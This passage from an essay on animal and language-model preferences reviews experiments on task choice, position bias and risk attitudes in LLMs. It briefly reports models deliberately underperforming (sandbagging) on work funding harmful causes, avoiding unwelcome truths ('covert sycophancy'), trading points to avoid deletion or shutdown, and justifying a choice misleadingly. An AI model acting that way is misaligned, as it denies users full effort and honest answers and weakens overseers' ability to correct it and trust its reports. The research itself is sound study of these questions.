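If Silberberg and colleagues are right, the monkeys still have a preference, but it is for food that arrives sooner. Their explanation doesn't affect the price experiment. They accept that result and say it adds to other demonstrations linking human economic behaviour to that of other primates.

Lakshminarayanan, Chen and Santos (2011), in *The evolution of decision-making under risk*, later studied how framing affects monkeys' attitudes to risk. People tend to take risks when options look like losses and avoid them when the same options look like gains. The review *Nonhuman gamblers* concludes that other animals apparently share this tendency. *The adaptive value of probability distortion and risk-seeking in macaques’ decision-making* (2021) reports that nine macaques who bet on gains and losses behaved,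 overall, as prospect theory predicts.

Rats and pigeons seem to differ from monkeys here. According to Chen and colleagues, Kagel's group found that rats and pigeons broadly followed expected utility theory with some systematic deviations, which prospect theory did not explain. This difference fits Guala's view that no single science will explain every agent's preferences.

### Mice, hermit crabs and jellyfish

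Guala thinks we know that some much simpler animals have preferences "in the genuine sense of the term". If an animal's behaviour changes systematically as an experimenter varies the costs and benefits, the experimenter can find the point at which the animal is indifferent. In one of his examples, laboratory mice had to work for different kinds of water, and their behaviour fitted a well-defined demand curve.

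In another experiment, researchers gave electric shocks to hermit crabs, which live in shells that other animals have left behind. The crabs were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. A reflex that depended only on the shock would have driven them out of either shell just as readily. The quality of the shell affected how much shock the crabs would put up with, much as the price of his favourite pizza affects where Tony eats.

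Jellyfish have nerves but no brain. Guala uses them as an example of preferences with a "bio-physical" causal basis, citing a marine biologist's finding that a control centre coordinates their behaviour when different stimuli tend to produce different responses. By his own standard, this is weaker evidence than he has for mice and crabs, because he mentions no experiment that varied what the jellyfish had to give up for each response. The control centre may settle conflicts between responses in the same way whatever the jellyfish has to give up.

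Kagel and Battalio cite a study that used protozoa, single-celled organisms with no nerves, to investigate how consumers respond to changes in prices and income. Using protozoa avoided the complicated effects of learning and training, which can alter a vertebrate's preferences during an experiment. Guala's account does not rule out such an organism in principle, because chemistry can fill the brackets in his formula if the organism's behaviour changes systematically with the costs.

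### What the animals have that a committee lacks

Animals in these experiments have three advantages as evidence: they give something up when they choose, they have bodily needs, and they can't be following verbal instructions or hints. But on the accounts of Guala, the functionalists and Ross, having a preference requires much less than this.

Guala's and Ross's accounts both require choices to respond to costs, but an opportunity cost is enough. Chen and colleagues' capuchins had plenty to eat outside the experiment, and their discs were useful to them only for buying food. A monkey that bought apple gave up the gelatin it could have had instead, just as a committee that appoints Smith gives up the chance to appoint Jones. For functionalists, costs are mainly a source of evidence about preferences, because a state could still move an agent towards one outcome rather than another if everything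 were free.

AG is a useful test of how Guala and Ross differ. If AG ignored prices, Guala can say that it had no disposition to buy more apple when apple became cheaper, and that it got more because the experimenters handed out two pieces at a time. Ross looks for a useful pattern, and AG's purchases do match those of a consumer who maximises utility. But "spends half its tokens on each food" describes those purchases just as briefly, so a utility function adds nothing to the description.

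None of the three positions requires every agent with preferences to have bodily needs. For Guala, hunger is part of the causal basis of a rat's preferences, while the preferences of committees and robots have other causes. Whether functionalists require anything similar depends on the theory they start from. In the small decision theory that defined Joan's beliefs and preferences, enjoying an outcome raises the agent's preference for it, so something that could not enjoy anything would not meet that condition. Dietrich and List do not need this condition. For Ross, needs help explain why a pattern lasts, but competition can also help explain why one lasts in a firm.

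Animals' lack of language is useful as evidence because it rules out some explanations of their choices. A rat can't have been told that sensible consumers buy less when prices rise, or guess from an instruction what the experimenter hopes to find. Capuchins also don't seem to treat price as a hint about quality. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* reports four experiments in which they learned what different kinds of ice, gelatin and cereal cost but never came to prefer the more expensive one. Animals can still follow other cues, such as an experimenter's position, which is why Chen and colleagues' experimenters kept swapping sides.

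Studying animals that can't talk also has a disadvantage for functionalists. Under the small decision theory, an agent reports its preferences when asked, which a rat can't do. The budget experiments test how prices affect choice and, to a lesser extent, what rats learn about their budgets. They leave the rest of the functional role largely untested, so they support Guala's and Ross's readings more directly than a functionalist's.

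The animal experiments are a good precedent for ascribing preferences to something that can't speak and may not reason, provided that its choices respond to what it must give up and pass tests that random choosers would fail. They are a weaker precedent for language models, even setting aside whether a model gives up anything when it chooses, because a model has learned from a great deal of text about what people choose and why. Its consistent choices could come from following that text, an explanation the experimenters never had to rule out for rats.

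## Twenty language models choosing their tasks

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a vast body of human writing (pre-training), then train it to act as a helpful assistant (post-training). Unlike a rat, the finished model can answer when someone asks what it prefers. Researchers have put thousands of such questions to dozens of models, and the answers are surprisingly orderly. But on each of the three accounts, orderly answers are only part of what a preference involves.

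### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues drew up 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked each model which state it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

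A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly, with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the curve that also described the monkeys' choices between juices. If x's average is 1 higher than y's, and σ² is 1/2 for both, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

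This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

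Some of the rankings are disturbing. For example, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But all the choices were hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that these are mainly stated preferences.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers a series of choices between two tasks. To give the choices consequences, they required each model to carry out the task it chose. They use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

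| Experiment | The two options | Choices per model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A shorter and a longer version of the same task | 900 |
| Questions | Two questions of different kinds, mostly from the website Quora | 900 |
| Occupations | Two professional assignments from different industries | 720 |

The model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then began the work. In the occupations experiment, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to save money, but they didn't tell the models they would.

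In the second and third experiments, they turned the choices into ratings like those of chess players. In simplified form, the probability that a model takes the first option is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂ + a)/400))

where R₁ and R₂ are the ratings of the two options and a is the advantage of coming first. A task rated 100 points above another wins 64% of the time if position makes no difference, and one rated 600 points above it wins 97% of the time. Estimating a separately keeps position bias out of the ratings.

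### Tedious lists

In the length experiment, a model might have to choose between converting 20 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius and converting 40. The other tedious tasks were sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA.

A model might pick the shorter list simply to write less. To control for this, Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of output. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this difference correlated strongly with capability (0.83). Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

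Wang and colleagues call this an aversion to tedium, but it could also be a tendency to avoid mistakes. Unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones have right and wrong answers, and the models had to answer without showing any working. A longer list of conversions offers more chances to make a mistake, so a model that tends to avoid mistakes would also take the short list. That would still be a preference, but it would be about accuracy. A tedious task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help separate the two explanations.

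### "Leisure" and unwelcome truths

The questions experiment used 180 real questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Wang and colleagues added a tenth category, "leisure". They let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent a question that would lead to similar writing. For example, one model's essay on fungi became a casually worded question about what makes fungi so special.

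Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the real ones, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while ethical judgements and product recommendations scored low with all 20 models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically more than 600 points.

Style is unlikely to explain the result. Models generally preferred well-written questions, but the researchers rejected real questions with grammatical problems and asked for some of the invented ones to be casual or lower-case. "Leisure" is a loose name for the category, though, since the fungi question could easily have gone under concept explanation, which the models also liked. The result shows that models tend to choose questions that call for what they would write anyway, but it doesn't show that they want a rest.

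In a further analysis of 514 questions, each model labelled the questions for 15 features, and the researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Models preferred questions where a good answer could help a lot (204 points). They avoided questions that were obscene (−463), that had a high risk of harm (−120), or whose asker would probably not welcome an honest answer (−310). At −310 points, a model would choose the question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

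Wang and colleagues call the last result covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids an unwelcome truth spares the user without lying. The avoidance is well supported, since it appeared in all 20 models, but the motive is less certain. A question with an unwelcome answer may also be one where the model is likely to be wrong about a stranger's life, and the 15 features don't measure that risk directly.

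The models largely agreed in how they ranked the ten categories of question, with a correlation of 0.79 for a typical pair. They agreed less about the nine industries, where the typical correlation was 0.53 and a few pairs hardly agreed at all. Professional, scientific and technical work generally ranked first and real estate last.

### Fewer cycles in stronger models

Wang and colleagues also looked for cycles, and found that more capable models produced fewer of them on the Quora-style questions (a correlation of −0.67). But when the experimenters shuffle the positions of the options, a model that always takes option A will produce as many cycles as one that chooses at random. Some of the weaker models had strong position biases, so their cycles might be poor evidence of how they rank the questions.

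Without the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which could be due to chance with only 14 models left. For occupational tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25, which is very weak evidence of a trend.

Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That fairly describes the models' choices, but if stronger models look more coherent only because position affects them less, they may not have better-ordered preferences about the tasks themselves. A safer finding is that stronger models favour some tasks over others more decisively. The measure of decisiveness excludes position bias and rises with capability for both questions (0.51) and occupations (0.55).

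### Giving up points to avoid deletion

A preference should also affect what an agent will give up. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, and its goal is to get as many as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another, picking 2 also earns free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at every level of severity.

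Mikaelson and colleagues found a coherent trade-off in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and no trade-off at all in 26. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the chance of deletion reached 50%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the third point at any risk of deletion, but the other consequences did not affect its choices. None of the coherent trade-offs involved free time, which is another reason to be careful with the word "leisure".

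The figure of 5 probably understates how often the models made trade-offs. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to move in one direction at every step from 0 to 10. With 50 runs per level, random variation will often reverse a small step. Sonnet 4.5's response to restrictions on its abilities, for instance, ranged from always to never, but it counts as "weak" because it wasn't smooth. Seventeen combinations counted as weak.

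On the other hand, a model that ignored the threats may have been following the instruction to maximise points. And since no deletion followed, the game shows what models do when a prompt describes a sacrifice, which may differ from what they would do if they faced a real one.

### Advice, refusals and essays

If a ranking is a preference, it should help predict behaviour outside the original questions. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked the models for help.

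When the user asked where to donate, the models' advice matched their rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. That isn't very surprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions. The refusals are better evidence, because all five models more often refused to give donation advice when they ranked the possible recipients low, although nobody had asked them to act on their preferences.

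The effect mostly disappeared when the models had to perform tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models did slightly better for recipients they ranked highly, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The clearest improvement was less than one percentage point. On longer tasks involving web searches and computer security, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

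Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affected the quality of their work. They fitted rankings to seven models' choices between policies and between groups whose lives might be saved. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

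| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a high-ranked outcome | Promise of a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Promise to fund a harmful cause | No promise | 40.5% |

The 51.2% result is indistinguishable from chance. The other three results show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference.

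One weakness of the main test is that it mostly compared good outcomes with each other. Three of the four sets of outcomes consisted of lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually good. But the models also did no better when promised a high-ranked outcome than when promised nothing, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 people.

The harmful causes did affect quality, but Zhou and Ackerman chose them because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, without using each model's own ranking. They say the effect looks like sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports that how persistently models work at a task that earns a donation depends on who receives it. Consequences can therefore change how hard models work, but the rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment didn't predict when they would.

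Rankings can also give wrong predictions in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict the outcome of the last round in several economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. No rounds follow the last one, so long-term strategy can't explain the error.

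### What newer models choose

Newer models have overtaken all 20 in Wang and colleagues' study. Anthropic tests some of its newest models for preferences and publishes the results in a "system card", a report released with the model. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had the model choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 invented ones. As with Anthropic's other models, the best predictors of its choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult each task was. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that required independent work.

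A preference for difficult work fits Wang and colleagues' finding that stronger models avoid tedious lists. It fits less well with the idea that they avoid mistakes, since difficult tasks usually offer more chances to fail. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that negative emotion in the model's everyday output comes almost entirely from failing at tasks. The two findings concern different models, and a model could prefer hard tasks and still show negative emotion when it fails at them.

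The same card reports that when Mythos 5.1 had to choose between being helpful and a change to its own circumstances, it chose the change less often than most earlier Claude models did. The card's tests cover only one family of models, and the developer ran them on its own products. The results suggest that preferences between tasks are not confined to older models, but they don't support the idea that stronger models always put more weight on their own interests.

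### Does doing a task cost a model anything?

In experiments with people, economists often give participants what they say they prefer, so that anyone who misreports a preference risks getting something worse. Wang and colleagues compare their design to this, but the comparison works only if it matters to a model which task it does, and that is part of what the experiment is meant to test. The models also named their choice before doing any work. None of the three experiments offered the same tasks without requiring the models to do them, so it is unknown whether the requirement changed any choices.

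A long task uses more computing power than a short one, but the experimenters paid for it, spending about $800 on the whole study. The models had no budget, and a long answer in one trial left them with no less computing power for the next. A model gave up only the chance to do the other task. A capuchin that bought apple instead of gelatin likewise gave up only the gelatin, but Chen and colleagues could change the price of apple and see whether the monkey bought more.

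An experimenter could also vary how much work an option requires of a model. Suppose a model can either recommend a product straight away or convert some temperatures and then answer the fungi question. The experimenter would increase the number of conversions until the model chose each option half the time. If that took 30 conversions, the number would be an exchange rate, like the 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid that one monkey treated as equal to a drop of water. If the model always chose the fungi question, however many conversions it required, its behavior would resemble Guala's example of a cocaine habit that doesn't respond to cost.

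Choices between two tasks also can't show whether either is a burden. Two tasks rated 600 points apart could be a pleasure and a chore, two pleasures, or two chores. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, deals with this by including a chance to opt out and rating it zero, as Anthropic did for Claude 4. The model would usually skip a task with a negative rating if it could. That would make the task a burden in the sense economists need, without showing that it is unpleasant.

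### Does training explain the choices away?

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent" because training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies sell models to do tedious work, so they have no reason to train an aversion to it, and they have no obvious reason to train a dislike of real estate. This shows at most that nobody intended the preferences. Training could still have produced them, since it has many unintended effects. Wang and colleagues couldn't compare the models with versions from before post-training to find out where the preferences came from.

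Pre-training is a plausible source. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, and suspect this is because different companies train on much of the same text. People often write about hating repetitive work, and a model could pick up the pattern without any developer rewarding it.

A disposition is no less real for having come from training. Tony avoids pepperoni because it once made him ill, but he still has a preference about it. Training would be a reason to doubt that the choices show preferences only if it had produced the answers without any wider disposition behind them. For example, if a developer trained a model to reply "I love explaining concepts" whenever someone asked about its tastes, the reply would be poor evidence of which tasks the model would take. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's answers often include a similar caveat,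 that it may describe its situation positively only because of its training.

Researchers can find out by looking at behaviour that such training would not have reached. The refusals in Slama and colleagues' study pass this test better than the rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's, which had no detectable effect on the models' writing. Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for this kind of lack of effect. Training in helpfulness may override a preference whenever the model has a job to do, or the rankings may reflect associations too weak to affect anything else. Researchers could test the first explanation by checking whether preferences affect performance more in models with less of that training.

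### How the three accounts read the evidence

Like Wang and colleagues, Guala treats preferences as dispositions to choose, but he would add that something must cause the choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a possible cause in two models, a pattern of internal activity that tracks their choices between tasks as the prompts change. Guala could therefore say that many of the 20 models prefer explaining concepts to recommending products, while leaving open whether the preference belongs to the model or to a persona.

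A dispositionalist should be more hesitant to count the models' rankings of lives and policies as preferences. A preference is normally a multi-track disposition, meaning that it shows up in several kinds of behaviour. These rankings predicted further answers to the same kind of question, but not how well the models wrote. Like Ryle's skater, whose behaviour didn't match his words, the models ranked one outcome far above another but worked no harder for it.

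A functionalist would want to know what the models believe. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its choices, then work out which preferences would best explain both. Bets on the weather couldn't provide this kind of evidence about Joan. According to Wang and colleagues, the models were only moderately coherent.

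Belief might also explain Zhou and Ackerman's result. Suppose an outcome is worth 100 to a model, and trying harder raises its chance of winning the competition by five percentage points. If the model thinks there is only a 1 in 50 chance that the sponsor is real, trying harder is worth 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1, and even a tiny disutility of effort would outweigh it. A functionalist could then say that the model has the preference but doesn't believe the promise. This reply is reasonable but needs evidence, since Zhou and Ackerman's experiment measured neither the models' beliefs about the sponsor nor any disutility of effort. Without that evidence, the rankings lack a central part of the functional role of preference, moving an agent towards the outcomes it prefers.

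Ross would start from how well the rankings predict choices. If a ranking correctly predicts 94% of choices, an observer who already has it needs only about a third of a bit to record each new choice, instead of a whole bit. That is a strong pattern by Dennett's standard, at least for choices of the same kind. In Wang and colleagues' results, the models also agree so closely about kinds of question that one ranking would roughly describe all 20, which shortens the description further. As with the million thermostats, a single utility function could describe the behavior of many different mechanisms.

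On Ross's view, a model could then count as an economic agent for an analyst predicting which questions it will choose, but not for one predicting the quality of its essays. Ross would also ask what maintains the pattern of choices, as competition may maintain a firm's. The text and training methods that the models' developers share probably maintain it here, so a company that changed its methods could produce a successor with a different ranking.

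## The same choice under different prompts: when a model's choices are stable enough to count

A company can change a model's ranking by retraining it, but a user may be able to reverse the model's choice just by reordering the options. In the task-choice experiments, the researchers either pooled answers from both orders or estimated position bias separately. Both methods produce an average. A model that chooses tea over coffee half the time might be indifferent between them, or it might always choose whichever drink is listed first.

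### Four conditions on a probability

Let P(x over y | c) be the probability that a model chooses x when a prompt offers x and y in context c. The context is everything in the prompt apart from the two options, including their order, their labels and the wording of the question. Before an observer concludes that the model prefers x to y, this probability should meet four conditions:

1. Stability. If c and c′ differ only in irrelevant ways, P(x over y | c) ≈ P(x over y | c′).
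2. Response to the offer. If x⁺ is a better version of x, P(x⁺ over y | c) > P(x over y | c).
3. Response to price. If choosing x comes to cost more, P(x over y | c) falls.
4. Response to information. If c* adds the news that x probably won't deliver what it promises, P(x over y | c*) < P(x over y | c).

"Better" here means better in some way that the model's other choices show it favours. A probability already at 0 or 1 may be unable to move further, so the last three conditions are easiest to test near the point of indifference.

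The strict form of the stability condition requires the probability of choosing x over y to stay about the same across prompts, while the lax form requires only that it stay on the same side of 1/2. A model that chooses x 95% of the time under one wording and 70% under another meets only the lax form. That is enough to rank x above y, but not to say how strongly the model prefers x.

Stability alone is weak evidence of a preference, because a model that chose by coin toss would pick each option about half the time under every prompt. Responding to a better offer isn't enough either, since a model can do that and still reverse its choice when the options are listed in the opposite order.

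### Who decides what is irrelevant?

The model's choices alone can't settle whether two prompts offer the same choice. If we followed Thoma in treating any feature that would change the choice as part of the option, we would have to count "tea, listed first" and "tea, listed second" as different options for a model with position bias. No change of order could then make the model inconsistent, so the stability condition would rule nothing out.

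The observer therefore has to decide which changes are relevant, and can get it wrong. The visitor who left when a friend offered tea or cocaine had learned something from the second offer, so the change of menu was relevant. Order can also be informative, as in search results that put the best match at the top. An experimenter can shuffle the options and tell the model that the order is random, but this works only if the model treats the order as random.

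A model might also prefer the option listed first because it is first. If so, this should affect its behaviour elsewhere, such as which item it names when a user offers to pick something from a list on its behalf. If position affects only which letter the model writes, it is more reasonable to treat position as part of how the model answers than what it prefers.

Other changes to the prompt are harder to classify. Whether the money belongs to a committee or a household could matter to a sensible adviser. Asking the model to play a different character may even change whose preference the observer is measuring.

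### Separating a preference from the pull of first place

Suppose a model picks x over y 80% of the time when x comes first and 40% of the time when x comes second. Converting each percentage p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), helps separate the effect of position from the effect of the options. An even chance has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, and 40% has −0.41.

Let v be the preference for x, and let a be the pull of first place. Position helps x when x comes first and hurts it when x comes second, so

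v + a = 1.39
v − a = −0.41

Half the sum gives v = 0.49, and half the difference gives a = 0.90. If we remove the effect of position by setting a to 0, the model chooses x with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.49)), or about 62%.

Averaging the two percentages gives 60%, which is close to the log-odds result. The methods differ more when a percentage is near 0% or 100%. For example, the average of 99% and 40% is about 70%, but the log-odds method would give 89%.

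In the original example, the effect of being listed first is almost twice as strong as the preference, and the model fails even the lax form of stability. The preference still affects its choices. With the same position bias and no preference, the model would choose x 71% of the time when x came first and 29% when x came second.

Two percentages always yield a v and an a, so they can't show whether position has a constant pull. To test that, an experimenter could improve x. If the improved x wins 92% of the time when it comes first, a constant pull of 0.90 implies it should win about 66% of the time when it comes second. If it instead wins 90% of the time when second, position matters less when one option is clearly better, and no single correction will work for every pair.

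### Twelve models and a choice of investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, applied the same correction to twelve models. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and their standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The model had to answer immediately with "A" or "B". For seven models, Buchanan and Foster could read the internal scores that determine the probability of each answer. For the other five, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated choices.

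They ran six tests, each with a top score of 1:

| Test | What the model has to do | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
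| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between A and B when a worse option C appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models therefore did well on tests of economic content and badly on tests of invariance to irrelevant features. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they put more than 95% of the probability, on average, on one of two identical portfolios. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score, 0.122, which corresponds to a change in log-odds of about 2.7, enough to turn a 50% probability into 94%.

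Only comparisons without a clear winner can reveal a model's attitude to risk, and position bias affects those comparisons. In the test reported in their appendix, Buchanan and Foster offered the seven open models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. But it happened in 14% of comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and the other had lower risk, and in 42% of those where the model's estimated utility for the two was equal. These results contradict the main text, where Buchanan and Foster argue that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical and nobody loses money by always taking the first.

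A high invariance score can also be misleading. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored best on both reflexivity and independence, but its internal scores responded least to what the portfolios offered. An extra unit of utility changed them by 0.039, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. Choosing by coin flip would have scored 1 on both tests, and part of Llama's apparent stability is weak preference.

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that each model values a portfolio at

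V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β is the aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10, and B returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25. A model at the bottom of the range values A at 4.6 and B at 5.9, so it favours B. A model at the top values A at 3.6 and B at 0.1, so it favours A.

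Estimates of a model's risk aversion can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so differences between models don't establish that each has its own attitude to risk. When Buchanan and Foster reworded the prompt, the highest estimate, for Mistral's Ministral 3, fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Llama 3.1 8B's estimate was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with more neutral wording and 0.0002 when the same figures appeared in a compact format. Llama's estimates thus varied far more across wordings than the twelve models' estimates did on a single wording. Gemma 4's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, so its aversion to risk is much more plausibly a preference, despite its poor scores for invariance.

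Asking models to reason before answering did not remove position bias. Of the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, three became more biased towards the first position, and the fourth switched to favouring the second. Training worked better. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to ignore position, one nearly neutral towards risk and the other averse to it. On new pairs of portfolios, both versions showed almost exactly the intended attitudes to risk and scored above 0.98 for reflexivity. Instability is therefore not inevitable in language models.

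### Money in six months or in ten years

A model's choices can be stable in one setting and depend on the order of the options in another. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 960 prompts each, asking them to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts also stated a time by which the decision had to pay off. The researchers varied the order and labels of the options, the size of the later payment and the scenario.

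With no deadline, some models usually chose the later payment in either order, while others depended heavily on position:

| Model | Chose later payment when it came second | Chose later payment when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |

Sonnet's overall figure is about 55%, which looks close to indifference. On the log-odds scale, it leans towards the later payment by 0.58 and towards the option listed second by 2.17. These figures are rough because they pool many prompts, but position clearly affects its choices much more than the payments do.

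The models also differed in how they responded to a larger later payment. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and always when it was $300,000. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 already chose it 94% of the time at $100,000, so a larger payment could not raise that rate much. A better test for Qwen would start with a smaller sum.

The deadlines test how the models respond to information. If the money has to arrive within one, two or five years, a payment in ten years is useless. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 almost always switched to the six-month payment. Qwen chose the ten-year payment about half the time, because of the order of the options rather than uncertainty. With a two-year deadline, it always chose the option listed first. Without a deadline, it had given the same answer in both orders 92% of the time.

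Rios-Sialer and colleagues give the Claude models less credit for their success because a simple rule explains it, which is to choose the early payment for any deadline under ten years. But the later payment always arrived in ten years, so a model that understood the problem perfectly would make the same choices. Moving the later payment to year four would distinguish the two explanations. With deadlines of 20 and 50 years, the smaller Claude models did fall back on position, which supports the researchers' suspicion about them, but Opus 4.7 did not.

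Changing the labels affected most models less than changing the order. The eight scenarios shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. Some of these shifts don't count against stability, because one scenario stressed long-term thinking, which is a good reason to choose the later payment.

The method of measurement also mattered. Under Ainslie's formula for discounting, a standard questionnaire put the impatience of a related model, Qwen3-4B, at 0.0025 per day, well below the human rate of about 0.013. The researchers then raised each later reward until the model switched to it, and the median estimate became 0.018, above the human rate. At 0.0025, $100 in 100 days is worth $80 today, and at 0.018 it is worth $36.

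### Inside one small model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the internal causes of these choices, mainly in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In one method, they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. Several methods pointed to roughly the second half of the network. The answer changed most when they copied the activity of a component in layer 24 that moves information from one part of the text to another.

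While the model was still reading the prompt, its activity already ordered deadlines from seconds to centuries. Its choice became visible only over the few markers between the user's message and the model's reply. Adding a fixed pattern of activity in layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which is causal evidence that activity in this region affects the choice.

The effect came mostly from layers 21 and 22 when neither prompt stated a deadline, but components in several later layers also mattered when both did. The comparison without deadlines used only ten pairs of prompts, so this difference needs more testing. The same region also carried information about whether an earlier chain of reasoning contained errors, so it isn't specific to choices about time.

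In other Qwen3 models, the important components lay at a similar relative depth, but copying any single one had less effect in the larger models. A large model's preference may therefore not be confined to a few components. When there was a deadline of one to five years, Qwen's choices followed the position of the options, even though researchers could trace some of their causes. Finding an internal cause of a choice therefore doesn't show that the choice is stable.

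### Reported principles and actual choices

If a model's preference is unstable, the model's description of it is unlikely to predict what the model does. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared how often models endorsed a principle when asked general questions with how often their choices in particular situations followed it. They rephrased each of the 23 general questions ten times. On average, the two frequencies differed by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They excluded a Claude model because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

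These figures overstate how unstable the models' preferences are. For example, GPT accepted sacrificing one person to save five, and chose to make a car swerve into one person rather than hit five. It refused when the car would swerve into two people. The extra victim changes the options, so a different answer isn't necessarily inconsistent.

In another case, GPT agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. When it played Peter, it chose the more attractive woman, but when it played Kate, it chose the richer man. The general question was about what people do, so GPT's answer to it was a belief. The example is better evidence that a model's explanation can be unreliable, because GPT justified Kate's choice by compatibility and did not mention that changing the chooser's sex had changed the answer.

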